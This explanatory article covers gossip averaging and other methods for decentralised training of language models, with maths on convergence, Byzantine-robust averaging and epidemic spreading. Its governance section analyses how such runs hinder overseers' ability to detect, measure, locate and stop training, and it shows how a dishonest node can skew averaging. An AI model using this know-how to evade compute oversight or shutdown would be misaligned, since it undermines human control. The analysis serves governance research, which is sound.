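# Randomised gossip averaging and the oversight of decentralised AI training

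## Training one model on many machines, and what an overseer needs to find

Gossip averaging lets a group of machines find the average of the numbers they hold without sending those numbers to a central collector. Each machine repeatedly averages its numbers with those of one or a few others, usually picked at random, and after many exchanges they all come close to the average of the whole group. Researchers have begun to use the method to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because it suits machines that are far apart and connected only by ordinary internet links.

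Decentralised training matters for AI governance because companies have so far trained the largest models in a few big data centres. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), many proposals for monitoring and regulating AI depend on this concentration, because compute (the processing power used for training) is easy to track when most of it is at a few sites.

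### What a training step does

A language model is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the operations, make up the trained model. Anyone with both and enough hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. In each step, a machine runs a batch of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position. Comparing these probabilities with the tokens that follow gives a single number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. A backward pass through the model then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimizer,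 a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, took about 235,000 such steps, according to Epoch AI.

A single machine soon runs out of memory when training a large model. Eight billion weights at four bytes each take up 32 gigabytes, and AdamW, a widely used optimizer, stores two more numbers for every weight, which brings the total to 96 gigabytes before any text is processed. Training on one machine would also take too long. According to *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. One GPU would need more than 2,400 years to do the work that many GPUs do in 54 days.

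The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every node (one machine, or a group of machines that takes part in the run as a unit) gets a complete copy of the model and its own portion of the text. Each of these copies is a replica. Because the nodes read different text they compute different gradients, and if each acted only on its own, the replicas would drift apart into separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data. If instead N nodes process equal shares of a batch and average their gradients,

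g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N,

then g is the gradient for the whole batch, and a node that applies it takes the same step that one enormous machine would have taken.

Sending g is slow because it contains one number for every weight. Epoch AI estimates that if DeepSeek v3 were trained over home connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending the update and getting the combined one back would take about eight days per step. The whole run would take about 5,000 years.

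### Combining the updates

In the most obvious arrangement, every node sends its gradient to a central server, which averages the gradients and returns the result. A server that does this, or a fixed group of machines that does it jointly, is an aggregator. All the traffic goes through the server, so if a thousand nodes each send a 32-gigabyte update, it receives 32 terabytes every round. Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr (2026), in *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce*, name congestion and limited scalability as the drawbacks of this design.

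An all-reduce is an operation that leaves every node with the exact average, without a server. In the ring version, which Fazel and colleagues analyse, the nodes form a circle and each sends only to the next. With four nodes, each node cuts its update into four chunks, a, b, c and d. Node 1 sends its chunk a to node 2, which adds its own chunk a and passes the sum to node 3. Node 3 does the same and passes the new sum to node 4. After three steps, node 4 has the total for chunk a. The other chunks travel round at the same time from different starting points, so each node now has the total for a different chunk. In three more steps, the nodes pass these totals round the circle until each has all four, then divide by four to get the average.

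Each node has then sent six quarter-sized chunks, or one and a half times its update. For N nodes the figure is 2(N − 1)/N times the update, which stays below two however many nodes join. That is why the method scales so well inside a data centre. Over long distances the delays are a bigger problem. Without random slowdowns, the operation takes

2(N − 1)(α + βM/N) + (N − 1)γM/N,

where M is the size of the update in bytes, α the delay before a transmission starts, β the time to send one byte and γ the time to add one. As N grows, the parts that depend on M level off, but 2(N − 1)α keeps growing. With a thousand nodes and a delay of a tenth of a second, which is plausible between continents, the delays alone add up to 200 seconds. A node also cannot begin a step before its neighbour's chunk has arrived, so one slow machine holds up the machines behind it. In standard data-centre software,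 one that disappears halfway through can end the job.

Exchanges among a few peers remove the need for the joint operation. In *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025), each node partly averages its weights with those of one random partner and draws a new partner for the next exchange, so no node has to wait for the whole group. The replicas differ a little at any given moment, because one exchange brings only two of them closer together and a node's contribution reaches the rest only through further exchanges with other partners.

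Nodes can also combine their work less often. The standard procedure for this is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). All k nodes start a round with the same weights θ. Each then takes many local steps, meaning ordinary training steps on its own data with no communication (500 in the main experiments), and arrives at its own weights θᵢ. The nodes average the differences between old and new weights, Δ = (1/k) Σ(θ − θᵢ), and a second optimizer applies Δ to θ. Every node starts the next round from the result. If the second optimizer only subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the plain average of the nodes' weights, but DiLoCo uses momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. With 500 local steps, the nodes communicate once where ordinary data parallelism would have communicated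 500 times. DiLoCo specifies when the nodes average but not which machine computes the average. A central server or an all-reduce can do it, and NoLoCo is essentially DiLoCo with averaging in small random groups instead.

### Splitting the model

DiLoCo requires every node to have room for the whole model. Model parallelism instead divides the model between nodes. The most common form over slow connections is pipeline parallelism. A language model consists of layers that operate one after another, and a pipeline stage is a block of consecutive layers. A node with the first stage processes some text and sends its output, numbers called activations, to a node with the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel back along the same route, and each node updates only the weights of its own stage. A home computer can therefore help train a model several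 times too large for its memory.

In data parallelism, replicas exchange updates as large as the model but can do so rarely, whereas a pipeline has to send activations across every boundary between stages for every piece of text. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives an example from Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet. For a model with 7.5 billion weights and a passage of about 4,000 tokens, the activations come to 67 megabytes, which take about five seconds to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Systems that run pipelines over the internet therefore compress activations heavily.

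A model split into stages still needs averaging. To process more text at once, a run normally has several replicas of each stage, and these drift apart just as replicas of a whole model do. The nodes that share a stage therefore have to average their updates or weights. For each stage, the choice is again between a server, an all-reduce and a few peers.

Engineers routinely spread one model's weights over many chips inside a data centre. If those chips all belong to one node, that node still holds all the weights. A run is full-copy if every node holds all the weights, and split-model if each node holds only part of them.

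### Two separate choices

A developer can remove the aggregator without removing full copies of the model, or the reverse. People may mean either change when they call a run "decentralised".

In the NoLoCo experiments, Kolehmainen and colleagues trained the same small model on eight GPUs twice, once as eight full copies and once as four copies, each split into two stages. Random pairs did the averaging both times.

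Two systems from Pluralis Research both divide the model into stages but differ in which nodes do the averaging. In Node-0, the nodes that share a stage perform an all-reduce in which each averages a portion of the update. With three nodes, each collects one third of the update from the other two, averages it and sends it back. The later system, Agora, uses a similar operation, but only nodes run by Pluralis do the averaging. Contributors send in their weights and receive the result. Avraham and colleagues explain that if contributors did the averaging, one who left in the middle of a round would leave a slice of the model unaveraged. Restricting the averaging to Pluralis's nodes makes them an aggregator, while each worker still holds a single stage.

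The remaining combination, an aggregator with full copies, is the most familiar. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, Decoupled DiLoCo. Each node trains its own copy of the model and sends it, fragment by fragment, to a central synchroniser, which merges the copies and returns the result. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google has used the system to train one model across four US regions.

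| | Every node holds a full copy | Each node holds a part |
|---|---|---|
| **Aggregator** | Decoupled DiLoCo, by Douillard, Rush and colleagues: a central synchroniser merges whole models | Agora, by Avraham and colleagues: the operator's own nodes average each stage |
| **No aggregator** | NoLoCo, by Kolehmainen and colleagues, with a single stage: random pairs average whole models | Node-0, as Snewin describes it: nodes within a stage each average a share of the update |

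Some designs split the aggregator too. In *DiPaCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024) build a model from interchangeable modules, and each node trains one path through them. Several servers each average only certain modules, so the complete model is never in one place.

Gossip averaging by itself changes only the row, because it removes the collector but leaves every node with a nearly identical copy of the entire model. Even when a model is split into stages, an organisation that runs nodes in every stage can still assemble the whole model.

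### What an overseer needs to find

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, argues that compute governance is powerful because outsiders can detect compute, quantify it and deny access to it, and because its supply chain is concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that most of the monitoring and enforcement mechanisms it reviews assume large clusters in identifiable data centres. Finding such a cluster makes it much easier for an inspector to learn everything else about the run. When the nodes belong to many owners in many places, an overseer has to answer four questions separately.

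*Is a run taking place?* *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. A site of that size is hard to hide. A home computer draws little power, and under a procedure like DiLoCo it may communicate only about once every half hour. If the run has an aggregator, every node stays in contact with one address, which an observer can look for. If nodes instead average in random pairs, there is no such address, but new nodes still need a way to find the others. Node-0 uses "seed" machines for this.

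*How much compute does it use?* The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate for training a language model is six FLOP per weight per training token, so a model with ten billion weights trained on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. If a thousand nodes share the run equally, each performs a thousandth of that, and inspecting one node reveals little about the total unless that node can also read the run's shared records. In Decoupled DiLoCo, every node reports its steps and tokens to the synchroniser, which can therefore compute the total. Agora keeps a tally without a server, because its nodes post their sample counts in a distributed hash table, a directory whose contents are spread over the participants. In either case, an overseer would need access to the records and some reason to trust figures that the participants supply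 themselves.

*Where are the weights?* In a full-copy run, every node holds a complete set, and in Decoupled DiLoCo the synchroniser does too. In a split-model run, a complete set requires at least one node from each stage. Having many copies makes an audit easier, because an auditor needs only one complete set, but it makes a recall much harder, because a recall has to reach all of them.

*Who can stop it?* Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where a single server (the aggregator) does the averaging, from operational centralisation, where an organisation assigns tasks to the machines and monitors them. Removing the aggregator ends only algorithmic centralisation. Agora, for instance, admits nodes through a gatekeeper service that the operator controls, so an overseer could intervene there even if contributors did all the averaging. Switching off individual nodes may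 accomplish little, because engineers design these systems to survive failures. Decoupled DiLoCo can continue with a single node reporting, though not without its synchroniser. A run with neither an aggregator nor an organiser would have no obvious point of intervention. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* refers to this difficulty in its title. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that was fully decentralised in this sense, but some developers had made it their stated goal.

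## Random pairwise averaging and its convergence guarantee

Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues gave the standard analysis of gossip averaging in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (2006), with networks of cheap sensors in mind. For example, several sensors measure the same temperature, each with some random error, and the best estimate is the average of their readings. The sensors have little power, may drop out at any time and have no central machine to report to. Boyd and colleagues worked out how quickly random exchanges between neighbours bring every sensor close to the average. Their result is about one number per node, but it also applies to a model with billions of weights, because two nodes that average their models average each weight separately and in the same way.

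### The algorithm

A network has n nodes, and node i starts with the number xᵢ. Two nodes are neighbours if they can communicate directly. The designer chooses a table of probabilities P, where Pᵢⱼ is the chance that node i contacts neighbour j on its turn. The algorithm then repeats three steps.

1. Each node has a clock that ticks at random moments, on average once per unit of time. The next tick is equally likely to come from any node. Call that node i.
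2. Node i picks a neighbour j with probability Pᵢⱼ.
3. The two nodes exchange their numbers and both adopt the mean, (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2. All other nodes keep what they have.

Nodes do not need a shared schedule or a list of all participants. Suppose four nodes hold 8, 0, 4 and 12, so the true average is 6. The last column below shows the sum of the squared distances from 6.

| Contact | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Total squared error |
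|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 80 |
| Nodes 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Nodes 2 and 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Nodes 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Nodes 3 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

This order of contacts was lucky. Chatterjee, Diaconis and colleagues (2019) show in *A phase transition for repeated averages* that the exact average can be reached from any starting values in finitely many contacts only if the number of nodes is a power of two. Three nodes that start with 1, 0 and 0, for example, never reach it, because repeated halving produces only fractions whose denominators are powers of two, such as 3/8, and the average is 1/3. In general, the values get ever closer to the average without reaching it.

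A contact between i and j amounts to multiplying the list of all values, x, by the matrix

Wᵢⱼ = I − (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ / 2,

where I is the identity matrix and eᵢ is a column of zeros with a 1 in position i. For nodes 1 and 2 out of four, this is

```
½  ½  0  0
½  ½  0  0
0  0  1  0
0  0  0  1
```

Every column of the matrix adds up to 1, so the multiplication leaves the sum of the values unchanged (24 in every row of the table above). The average therefore stays the same, whichever pairs meet. Every row of the matrix also adds up to 1, so once all the values are equal, they stay equal.

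### How fast the errors shrink

Let y be the list of errors, meaning each node's value minus the true average, and let ‖y‖² be the total squared error. Divided by n, this is the disagreement between the nodes. A contact turns y into Wᵢⱼy, and the new total squared error is

‖Wᵢⱼy‖² = yᵀWᵢⱼᵀWᵢⱼy = yᵀWᵢⱼy.

The last step holds because averaging the same pair twice has the same effect as averaging it once. Averaging xᵢ and xⱼ lowers the total by (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2. In the first contact above, 8 and 0 were averaged, so the total fell by 32.

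Which pair meets is random, with probability Pᵢⱼ/n for i contacting j. Averaging over all the possibilities gives the expected averaging matrix

W = Σ Pᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ / n.

If P is symmetric, so that i is as likely to pick j as j is to pick i, this simplifies to W = (1 − 1/n)I + P/n. After one more contact, the expected total squared error is yᵀWy.

How large yᵀWy can be depends on the eigenvalues of W. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The largest eigenvalue of W is 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all nodes have the same value. The errors contain none of this pattern, because they add up to zero. The second largest eigenvalue, λ₂, belongs to the kind of disagreement that contacts remove most slowly. The expected total squared error therefore shrinks by at least the factor λ₂ at each contact, and after k contacts

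E‖y(k)‖² ≤ λ₂ᵏ ‖y(0)‖².

The spectral gap, 1 − λ₂, is the guaranteed fractional reduction per contact.

An expected value leaves room for unlucky runs, so Boyd and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of probability. The averaging time for accuracy ε is the smallest number of contacts k such that, from any starting values,

Pr( ‖x(k) − average‖ / ‖x(0)‖ ≥ ε ) ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.01, the chance that the remaining error exceeds 1% of the size of the starting values is at most 1%. Their main theorem, which they had also given in a conference paper, *Gossip Algorithms*, by Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, confines the averaging time to

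0.5 · log(1/ε) / log(1/λ₂) ≤ T(ε) ≤ 3 · log(1/ε) / log(1/λ₂).

The upper bound follows from the decay formula and Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its expected value with probability at most 1/c. The probability defined above is therefore at most λ₂ᵏ/ε², which falls to ε once λ₂ᵏ = ε³. For the lower bound, Boyd and colleagues start the nodes in the pattern that decays most slowly, the eigenvector for λ₂. The two bounds differ by a factor of six, so for a given ε, λ₂ determines the algorithm's speed to within that factor.

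For ε = 0.01, the upper bound is ln(10⁶)/ln(1/λ₂) contacts, which reduces the bound on expected squared error to 0.01³, or one millionth, of its initial value. The number of contacts depends heavily on which nodes can contact each other. If each node can contact any other with equal probability, λ₂ = 1 − 1/(n − 1). Chatterjee and colleagues show that the decay formula is exact in this case, not just a bound. If the nodes form a ring and each can contact only its two neighbours, λ₂ = 1 − (1 − cos(2π/n))/n.

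| Nodes | Who can meet | Spectral gap | Contacts for a millionfold cut | Contacts per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | any pair | 0.143 | 90 | 23 |
| 8 | neighbours on a ring | 0.0366 | 371 | 93 |
| 1,000 | any pair | 0.0010 | 13,800 | 28 |
| 1,000 | neighbours on a ring | 0.00000002 | 700 million | 1.4 million |

The last column counts both partners in every contact. When any pair of nodes can meet, the figure in that column hardly changes between 8 nodes and 1,000. On a large ring, doubling the number of nodes multiplies the total number of contacts by about eight.

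Contacts can also take place simultaneously, with all n nodes (n being even) pairing off at random in each round and every pair averaging its values. A node's new error is half the sum of its own and its partner's, and the partner's error on average slightly offsets its own because all the errors add up to zero. Each round therefore reduces the expected total squared error to (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)) of its previous value, which is always less than half. Twenty rounds are enough to cut the expected total squared error by a factor of a million, whether there are a hundred nodes or a million.

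Pairing off every node takes coordination, so the first synchronous scheme of Boyd and colleagues relies on a central entity to choose the pairs. They then give a scheme that needs no central entity. In every round, each node flips a coin to decide whether to call or wait. Each caller picks a random neighbour, and a waiting node responds only if exactly one caller has picked it. Some nodes sit out each round, which increases the time needed by a constant factor if all nodes have the same number of neighbours.

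Gossip needs far more traffic than a ring all-reduce to compute an accurate average. With 1,000 nodes and a 32-gigabyte model, each node sends about 900 gigabytes over 28 contacts. In a ring all-reduce, each node sends less than 64 gigabytes and gets the exact average. Systems such as NoLoCo limit traffic by making a single exchange before returning to training, so their replicas never come close to agreeing this accurately.

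### Why the shape of the network decides the speed

Random walks explain the gap between the ring and the open network. Suppose one node starts with the value 1 and every other node with 0. A walker starts at the first node and, whenever its current node takes part in a contact, moves to the other node with probability one half. Yao and Zhang (2026) note in *Repeated averaging on random d-regular graphs* that the expected value at any node at a given time equals the probability that the walker is there at that time. The expected values therefore even out as the walker becomes equally likely to be at any node.

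A walk's mixing time is the time it takes to become almost equally likely to be at any node. Boyd and colleagues prove that, for symmetric P and an error that shrinks as a power of 1/n, the averaging time is of the order of log n plus the mixing time. They measure time so that each node's clock ticks once per unit on average. On a ring, the walker moves back and forth and needs on the order of n² moves to get round. Any bottleneck also slows averaging. If two large clusters of machines share a single link, each cluster soon agrees internally, but the difference between the clusters shrinks slowly because they can exchange values only through that link.

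Wireless sensors are an intermediate case. Boyd and colleagues model them as a geometric random graph, in which n nodes are scattered at random over a unit square and any two less than r apart are linked. The averaging time is of order (log n)/r², so halving the radio range makes averaging take about four times as long. If r² is much below (log n)/n, the network becomes disconnected. Close to that limit, the averaging time grows in proportion to n, which is much worse than in a network where every node can reach every other.

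In an expander, a network without bottlenecks, the spectral gap of the walk stays above a fixed value no matter how many nodes join, so the averaging time depends only on the desired accuracy. Boyd and colleagues point out that one popular model of the internet is an expander, and conclude that information exchange over peer-to-peer networks should be extremely fast. However, they measure time in contacts, and a contact that takes a few milliseconds between sensors can take an hour when it transfers a large model over a home connection.

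Designers of a training run over the internet can choose its network more freely than designers of a sensor network can, because software can usually connect any two machines. They also do not need many links per machine. Yao and Zhang study random networks in which every node has the same number of links, d ≥ 3. They start with all the value at one node and add up the absolute errors across nodes. This sum stays near its maximum until a time proportional to log n, then falls to almost zero over a comparatively short period.

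When any pair can meet, the halfway point of this fall comes at ½ n log₂ n contacts, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. One contact can at most halve a value, so the starting value of 1 needs about log₂ n halvings to reach 1/n. With 1,000 nodes, the halfway point comes after about ten contacts per node, or 5,000 in total. A single node's contribution takes roughly as long to spread evenly over the rest. It takes much longer with only three links per node. According to the leading term in Yao and Zhang's formulas, the random walk alone then needs about 60 contacts per node to mix among 1,000 nodes.

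Yao and Zhang also prove that averaging takes longer than the random walk by a constant factor, even though the expected values match the walk exactly. The expected value at a node is an average over all possible orders of contacts. In any one run the values are more uneven, with most of the total concentrated on fewer nodes.

For a given network, the designer's best choice of probabilities P minimises λ₂ of W, subject to the conditions that no probability is negative, each node's probabilities add up to 1, and Pᵢⱼ is zero where no link exists. Boyd and colleagues show that this is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints include a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Such problems are convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. In 2006 standard solvers could handle about a thousand links, and slower methods up to a hundred thousand.

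Solving the program centrally would require a map of the whole network, which a decentralised method is meant to avoid, so Boyd and colleagues have the nodes solve it together. Each node uses further gossip to estimate its own entry uᵢ in the eigenvector for λ₂, then raises the probability of each link in proportion to (uᵢ − uⱼ)². These differences tend to be largest across bottlenecks, so the extra contacts are concentrated there. This optimisation is often unnecessary. On geometric random graphs, for example, picking a neighbour uniformly at random takes the same order of time as the best possible scheme.

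### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation assumes that the nodes start with fixed values, the network is connected, the random draws are independent, every contact conserves the sum, and all nodes follow the procedure. Real systems sometimes violate each of these assumptions, and the consequences differ greatly from one to another.

The convergence guarantee assumes fixed values, but during training every node keeps changing its weights between contacts. If these changes are unrelated to the current errors and add an amount s to the expected total squared error after each contact, the error levels off where averaging removes as much as the changes add, and the nodes never fully agree. That level is at most s/(1 − λ₂), where 1 − λ₂ is the spectral gap. With eight nodes, this limit is 7s if any pair can meet and about 27s on a ring.

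*A connected network.* If nodes 1 and 2 in the four-node example lose contact with nodes 3 and 4 at the start, the first pair settles on 4 and the second on 8. If the link returns, further contacts bring all four nodes to 6, because the total is still 24. Gossip therefore copes well with temporary faults. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) points out that when devices pause or disconnect, information can still travel by other routes, without any global synchronisation. But a node that leaves permanently takes its current value with it, which can change the average the others reach. If node 4 leaves before its first contact, the other three settle on 4.

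*Independent draws.* A faulty random-number generator that always paired node 1 with node 2 and node 3 with node 4 would have the same effect as a broken link. So would a rule that lets nodes average only with partners whose values are close to their own. Sociologists use such a rule, the Deffuant model, to study how opinions form.

Each exchange must conserve the sum of the values, so either both partners update or neither does. Suppose that node 1, which holds 8, and node 2, which holds 0, send each other their values, but the message to node 1 is lost. Node 2 moves to 4 while node 1 stays at 8. This raises the sum of the four nodes' values from 24 to 28, so the group moves towards an average of 7 instead of 6, even if every later exchange succeeds. The error cannot be detected from the remaining values. Rounding can cause smaller shifts of the same kind. In push-sum, a variant of gossip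 for one-way messages, nodes send a weight with each value, so partners do not have to update together.

The convergence guarantee requires every node to follow the procedure, and a single node that never updates, called a stubborn node, is enough to break it. When a regular node i meets a stubborn node with the value z, node i moves to (xᵢ + z)/2 and the stubborn node stays at z, in the notation of *Almost Exact Recovery in Gossip Opinion Dynamics over Stochastic Block Models* (2023). Each such contact pulls the group towards z, so all the other nodes eventually arrive at z whatever their starting values, as *Robust Consensus in Distributed Networks using Total Variation* (2013) proves for averaging with fixed weights. Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson reach the same conclusion under weaker conditions in *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019). If several stubborn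 nodes hold different values, the other nodes' values keep fluctuating and never settle, according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018).

This takeover is slower in larger groups. If any pair can meet, each contact moves the average of the regular nodes, in expectation, 1/(n(n − 1)) of its remaining distance to z. With eight nodes, the average gets halfway to z after about 39 contacts. With 1,000 nodes, that takes about 690,000 contacts, or nearly 1,400 per node. The regular nodes in this larger group agree closely after 13,800 contacts, when their average has moved only 1.4% of the way. An observer who checked only whether the nodes agreed would miss the continuing drift.

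A stubborn node may just be broken, but a deliberate attacker can shift other nodes' values much faster because it can report a different value at each contact, however implausible. To move a partner from x to a target t in one contact, it reports 2t − x. If the partner holds 5 and the target is 100, the attacker reports 195. The partner then spreads the false value through its own normal contacts.

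### Robust gossip and its price

Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may do anything, including sending different values to different neighbours and colluding with other such nodes. The usual defence is to limit how much any one message can change the receiver's value.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) gives a practical rule for a node when at most b of its neighbours may be dishonest. The node subtracts its own value from those of all its neighbours at once. It then clips the differences, which means shrinking any that are larger than the 2b-th largest to that size. Finally, it moves its value by a fraction of the sum of the clipped differences.

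Suppose a node holds 5, its neighbours report 4, 6, 5.5, 7, 4.5 and 195, and b = 1. The second largest difference is 2, so the node treats the report of 195 as if it were 7. It then moves by a seventh of the sum of the adjusted differences, to about 5.6. The six honest nodes average 5.3, and plain averaging of all seven values would have given 32.4.

Gaucher and colleagues also prove a limit on what any defence can achieve. If every node is connected directly to every other, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement once a third or more of the nodes are Byzantine. Their practical rule works below a fifth, so among 1,000 nodes it tolerates up to 199. In sparser networks the limit depends on how well connected the honest nodes are to one another, so bottlenecks make a network easier to attack as well as slower. Gaucher and colleagues measure this connectivity by an eigenvalue that plays much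 the same role as the spectral gap. On a ring of eight honest nodes the eigenvalue is about 0.59, but their guarantee for the practical rule requires it to be above 4 if a node may have even one dishonest neighbour.

Robust gossip restores a weaker guarantee than the original. The honest nodes can still reach agreement, but only on an approximation of their average, because an attacker can always send values that are just believable enough to pass. In plain gossip among honest nodes, more rounds always help, but here these small distortions add up from one exchange to the next. With 100 dishonest nodes among 1,000, all able to reach one another, the bounds of Gaucher and colleagues imply that one round of clipped averaging leaves at most 44% of the honest nodes' initial squared error. If the nodes repeat the round until they agree, the bound on the squared error of their common value rises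 to four times the initial squared error, so they could in principle end up worse off than if they had never communicated. With 10 dishonest nodes, the bound after repeated rounds is about 6% of the initial squared error.

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026), which deals with combining rankings such as voters' preferences, also finds that as gossip continues, honest nodes disagree less but contamination from dishonest nodes spreads further through the network.

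Clipping also affects honest messages, since a node with unusual but genuine data looks much like an attacker. According to *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026), if clipping leaves every honest message with at least a fraction c of its normal influence, the guaranteed spectral gap is multiplied by c. At c = ½, the nodes may need about twice as many exchanges.

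Another approach is to discard extreme values. *Robust Distributed Estimation* (2025) describes how nodes can use gossip to compute a trimmed mean, which is the average after leaving out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values. Each node first estimates where its value ranks among all the values. As the exchanges continue, the share of corrupted values that the method can withstand approaches that of an exact trimmed mean. This protects against nodes that start with bad data but run the algorithm correctly, though not against nodes that also deviate from it during the exchanges.

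All these methods need several values to compare, but in random pairwise averaging a node receives one value at a time and can compare it only with its own. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) still choose partners at random but use more of them. In each round, every honest node requests the models of s randomly chosen peers and combines them with its own by a robust rule. Nodes accept only the models they request, so attackers cannot push theirs onto every node in every round.

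The sample size s must be large enough that honest models outnumber dishonest ones in every sample an honest node draws during the run. El Mrini and colleagues prove that s needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, n, which makes the total number of messages proportional to n log n. In a simulation of 100,000 nodes, 10% of them attackers, sampling 30 peers per node was enough to preserve an honest majority through 200 rounds. The simulation covered only the sampling, because training at that scale would have been too expensive. The training tests used small image classifiers. In one of them, with 3 attackers among 20 nodes, sampling 6 peers gave nearly 75% accuracy, about as good as sampling all 19.

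For a large language model, each node would have to download far more data than in ordinary pairwise averaging. If each of 30 peers sends a 32-gigabyte model, a node downloads 960 gigabytes per round instead of 32. Some error also remains however long training continues. It is proportional to the share of attackers in the sample and to G², where G measures how much the honest nodes' data differ. If all the honest nodes draw their text from one well-shuffled collection, G should be close to zero and the error largely disappears. The error matters more when participants bring their own data, because a robust rule may then suppress what an unusual participant has to contribute.

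Robust rules also work only if the number of dishonest nodes stays below a limit, which gossip cannot enforce. Anyone who can register enough nodes under different names can exceed it. An operator can guard against this by controlling admission, as Pluralis does with Agora's gatekeeper, but the run then depends on a central service again.

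## Random-walk and epidemic variants

In pairwise averaging, two nodes must be online at the same time, exchange values and update together. Related methods drop some of these requirements. Epidemic algorithms copy an item from node to node, push-sum and broadcast gossip send values one way, and random-walk methods pass a single model from node to node. In a training run, the choice of method determines how many nodes hold a working model at any moment and how soon one node's data influences the model.

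### Epidemic spreading

In the 1980s Xerox kept copies of a directory on several hundred servers around the world, and a change made at one server had to reach all the others. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy et al., 1989) reports that pairs of servers compared their copies at night and, when two disagreed, mailed the correct entry to every site. With 300 sites this could mean 90,000 messages a night, far more than the network could carry.

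Their alternative spreads an item like an infectious disease. In the "push" version, every node that has the item sends a copy to another node chosen at random each round. While few nodes have the item, almost every copy reaches a node that lacks it, so the number of holders roughly doubles each round, and ten doublings are enough to pass 1,000. Later, most copies go to nodes that already have the item. When nearly all n nodes are sending, each remaining node has a (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%, chance of receiving nothing in a given round. The number of nodes without the item therefore falls to about 37% of its previous value each round, and reaching the last of them takes about ln n further rounds. The total is log₂ n + ln n plus a constant, or about 17 rounds for 1,000 nodes.

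In the "pull" version, nodes that lack the item call other nodes. A caller still lacks the item after a round only if the node it called lacked it too, so if a fraction p lacks the item now, about p² will lack it after the next round. The item spreads very fast once p is small, but the start is unpredictable, because several rounds may pass before anyone calls the first holder. *Randomized Rumor Spreading*, by Karp, Schindelhauer and colleagues, therefore combines push and pull. The table follows 1,000 nodes, using expected numbers instead of random ones.

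| Round | Nodes without the item, push only | Push for ten rounds, then pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 5 | 969 | 969 |
| 10 | 439 | 439 |
| 11 | 251 | 193 |
| 12 | 119 | 37 |
| 13 | 49 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 19 | 0.002 |
| 17 | 1 | |

Push alone sends about 6,900 copies in 17 rounds. Switching to pull after round ten reduces the total to about 1,260, not far above the minimum of 999, because a node stops calling once it has the item. Karp and colleagues believed they had proved that no comparably simple method could keep the number of copies proportional to n. Mercier, Hayez and Matos (2017), in *Optimal epidemic dissemination*, found that the proof assumes connected nodes always transmit, although the model allows them to decline. Without that assumption, n copies plus a comparatively small number are enough. Both papers count only messages that contain the item and treat calls as free.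 This is reasonable for a trained model, since a request takes a few bytes and a needless copy may take 32 gigabytes.

Epidemic spreading is also hard to interrupt. Mercier and colleagues prove that pull still needs only a number of rounds proportional to log n if any fixed share of the nodes fails, or if each call fails with some fixed probability. Karp and colleagues give a version that works without a complete list of participants, using an address directory that has duplicates and omits some nodes.

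Nodes need a rule for when to stop sending an item. In one rule that Demers and colleagues simulated, a node stops after k calls to nodes that already had the item. With k = 1, 18% of 1,000 nodes never received it. With k = 5, that fell to 0.12%, but traffic rose from 1.7 to 6.7 messages per node. Occasional comparisons of the nodes' full databases get the item to the rest.

Deleting an item is harder than distributing it, because if one site simply erases its copy, the same mechanism soon brings back another from elsewhere. Demers and colleagues have the sites spread a "death certificate", a dated notice that cancels old copies wherever it meets them. Sites cannot store these notices for ever, so a site that comes back online after the others have discarded theirs can reintroduce the item.

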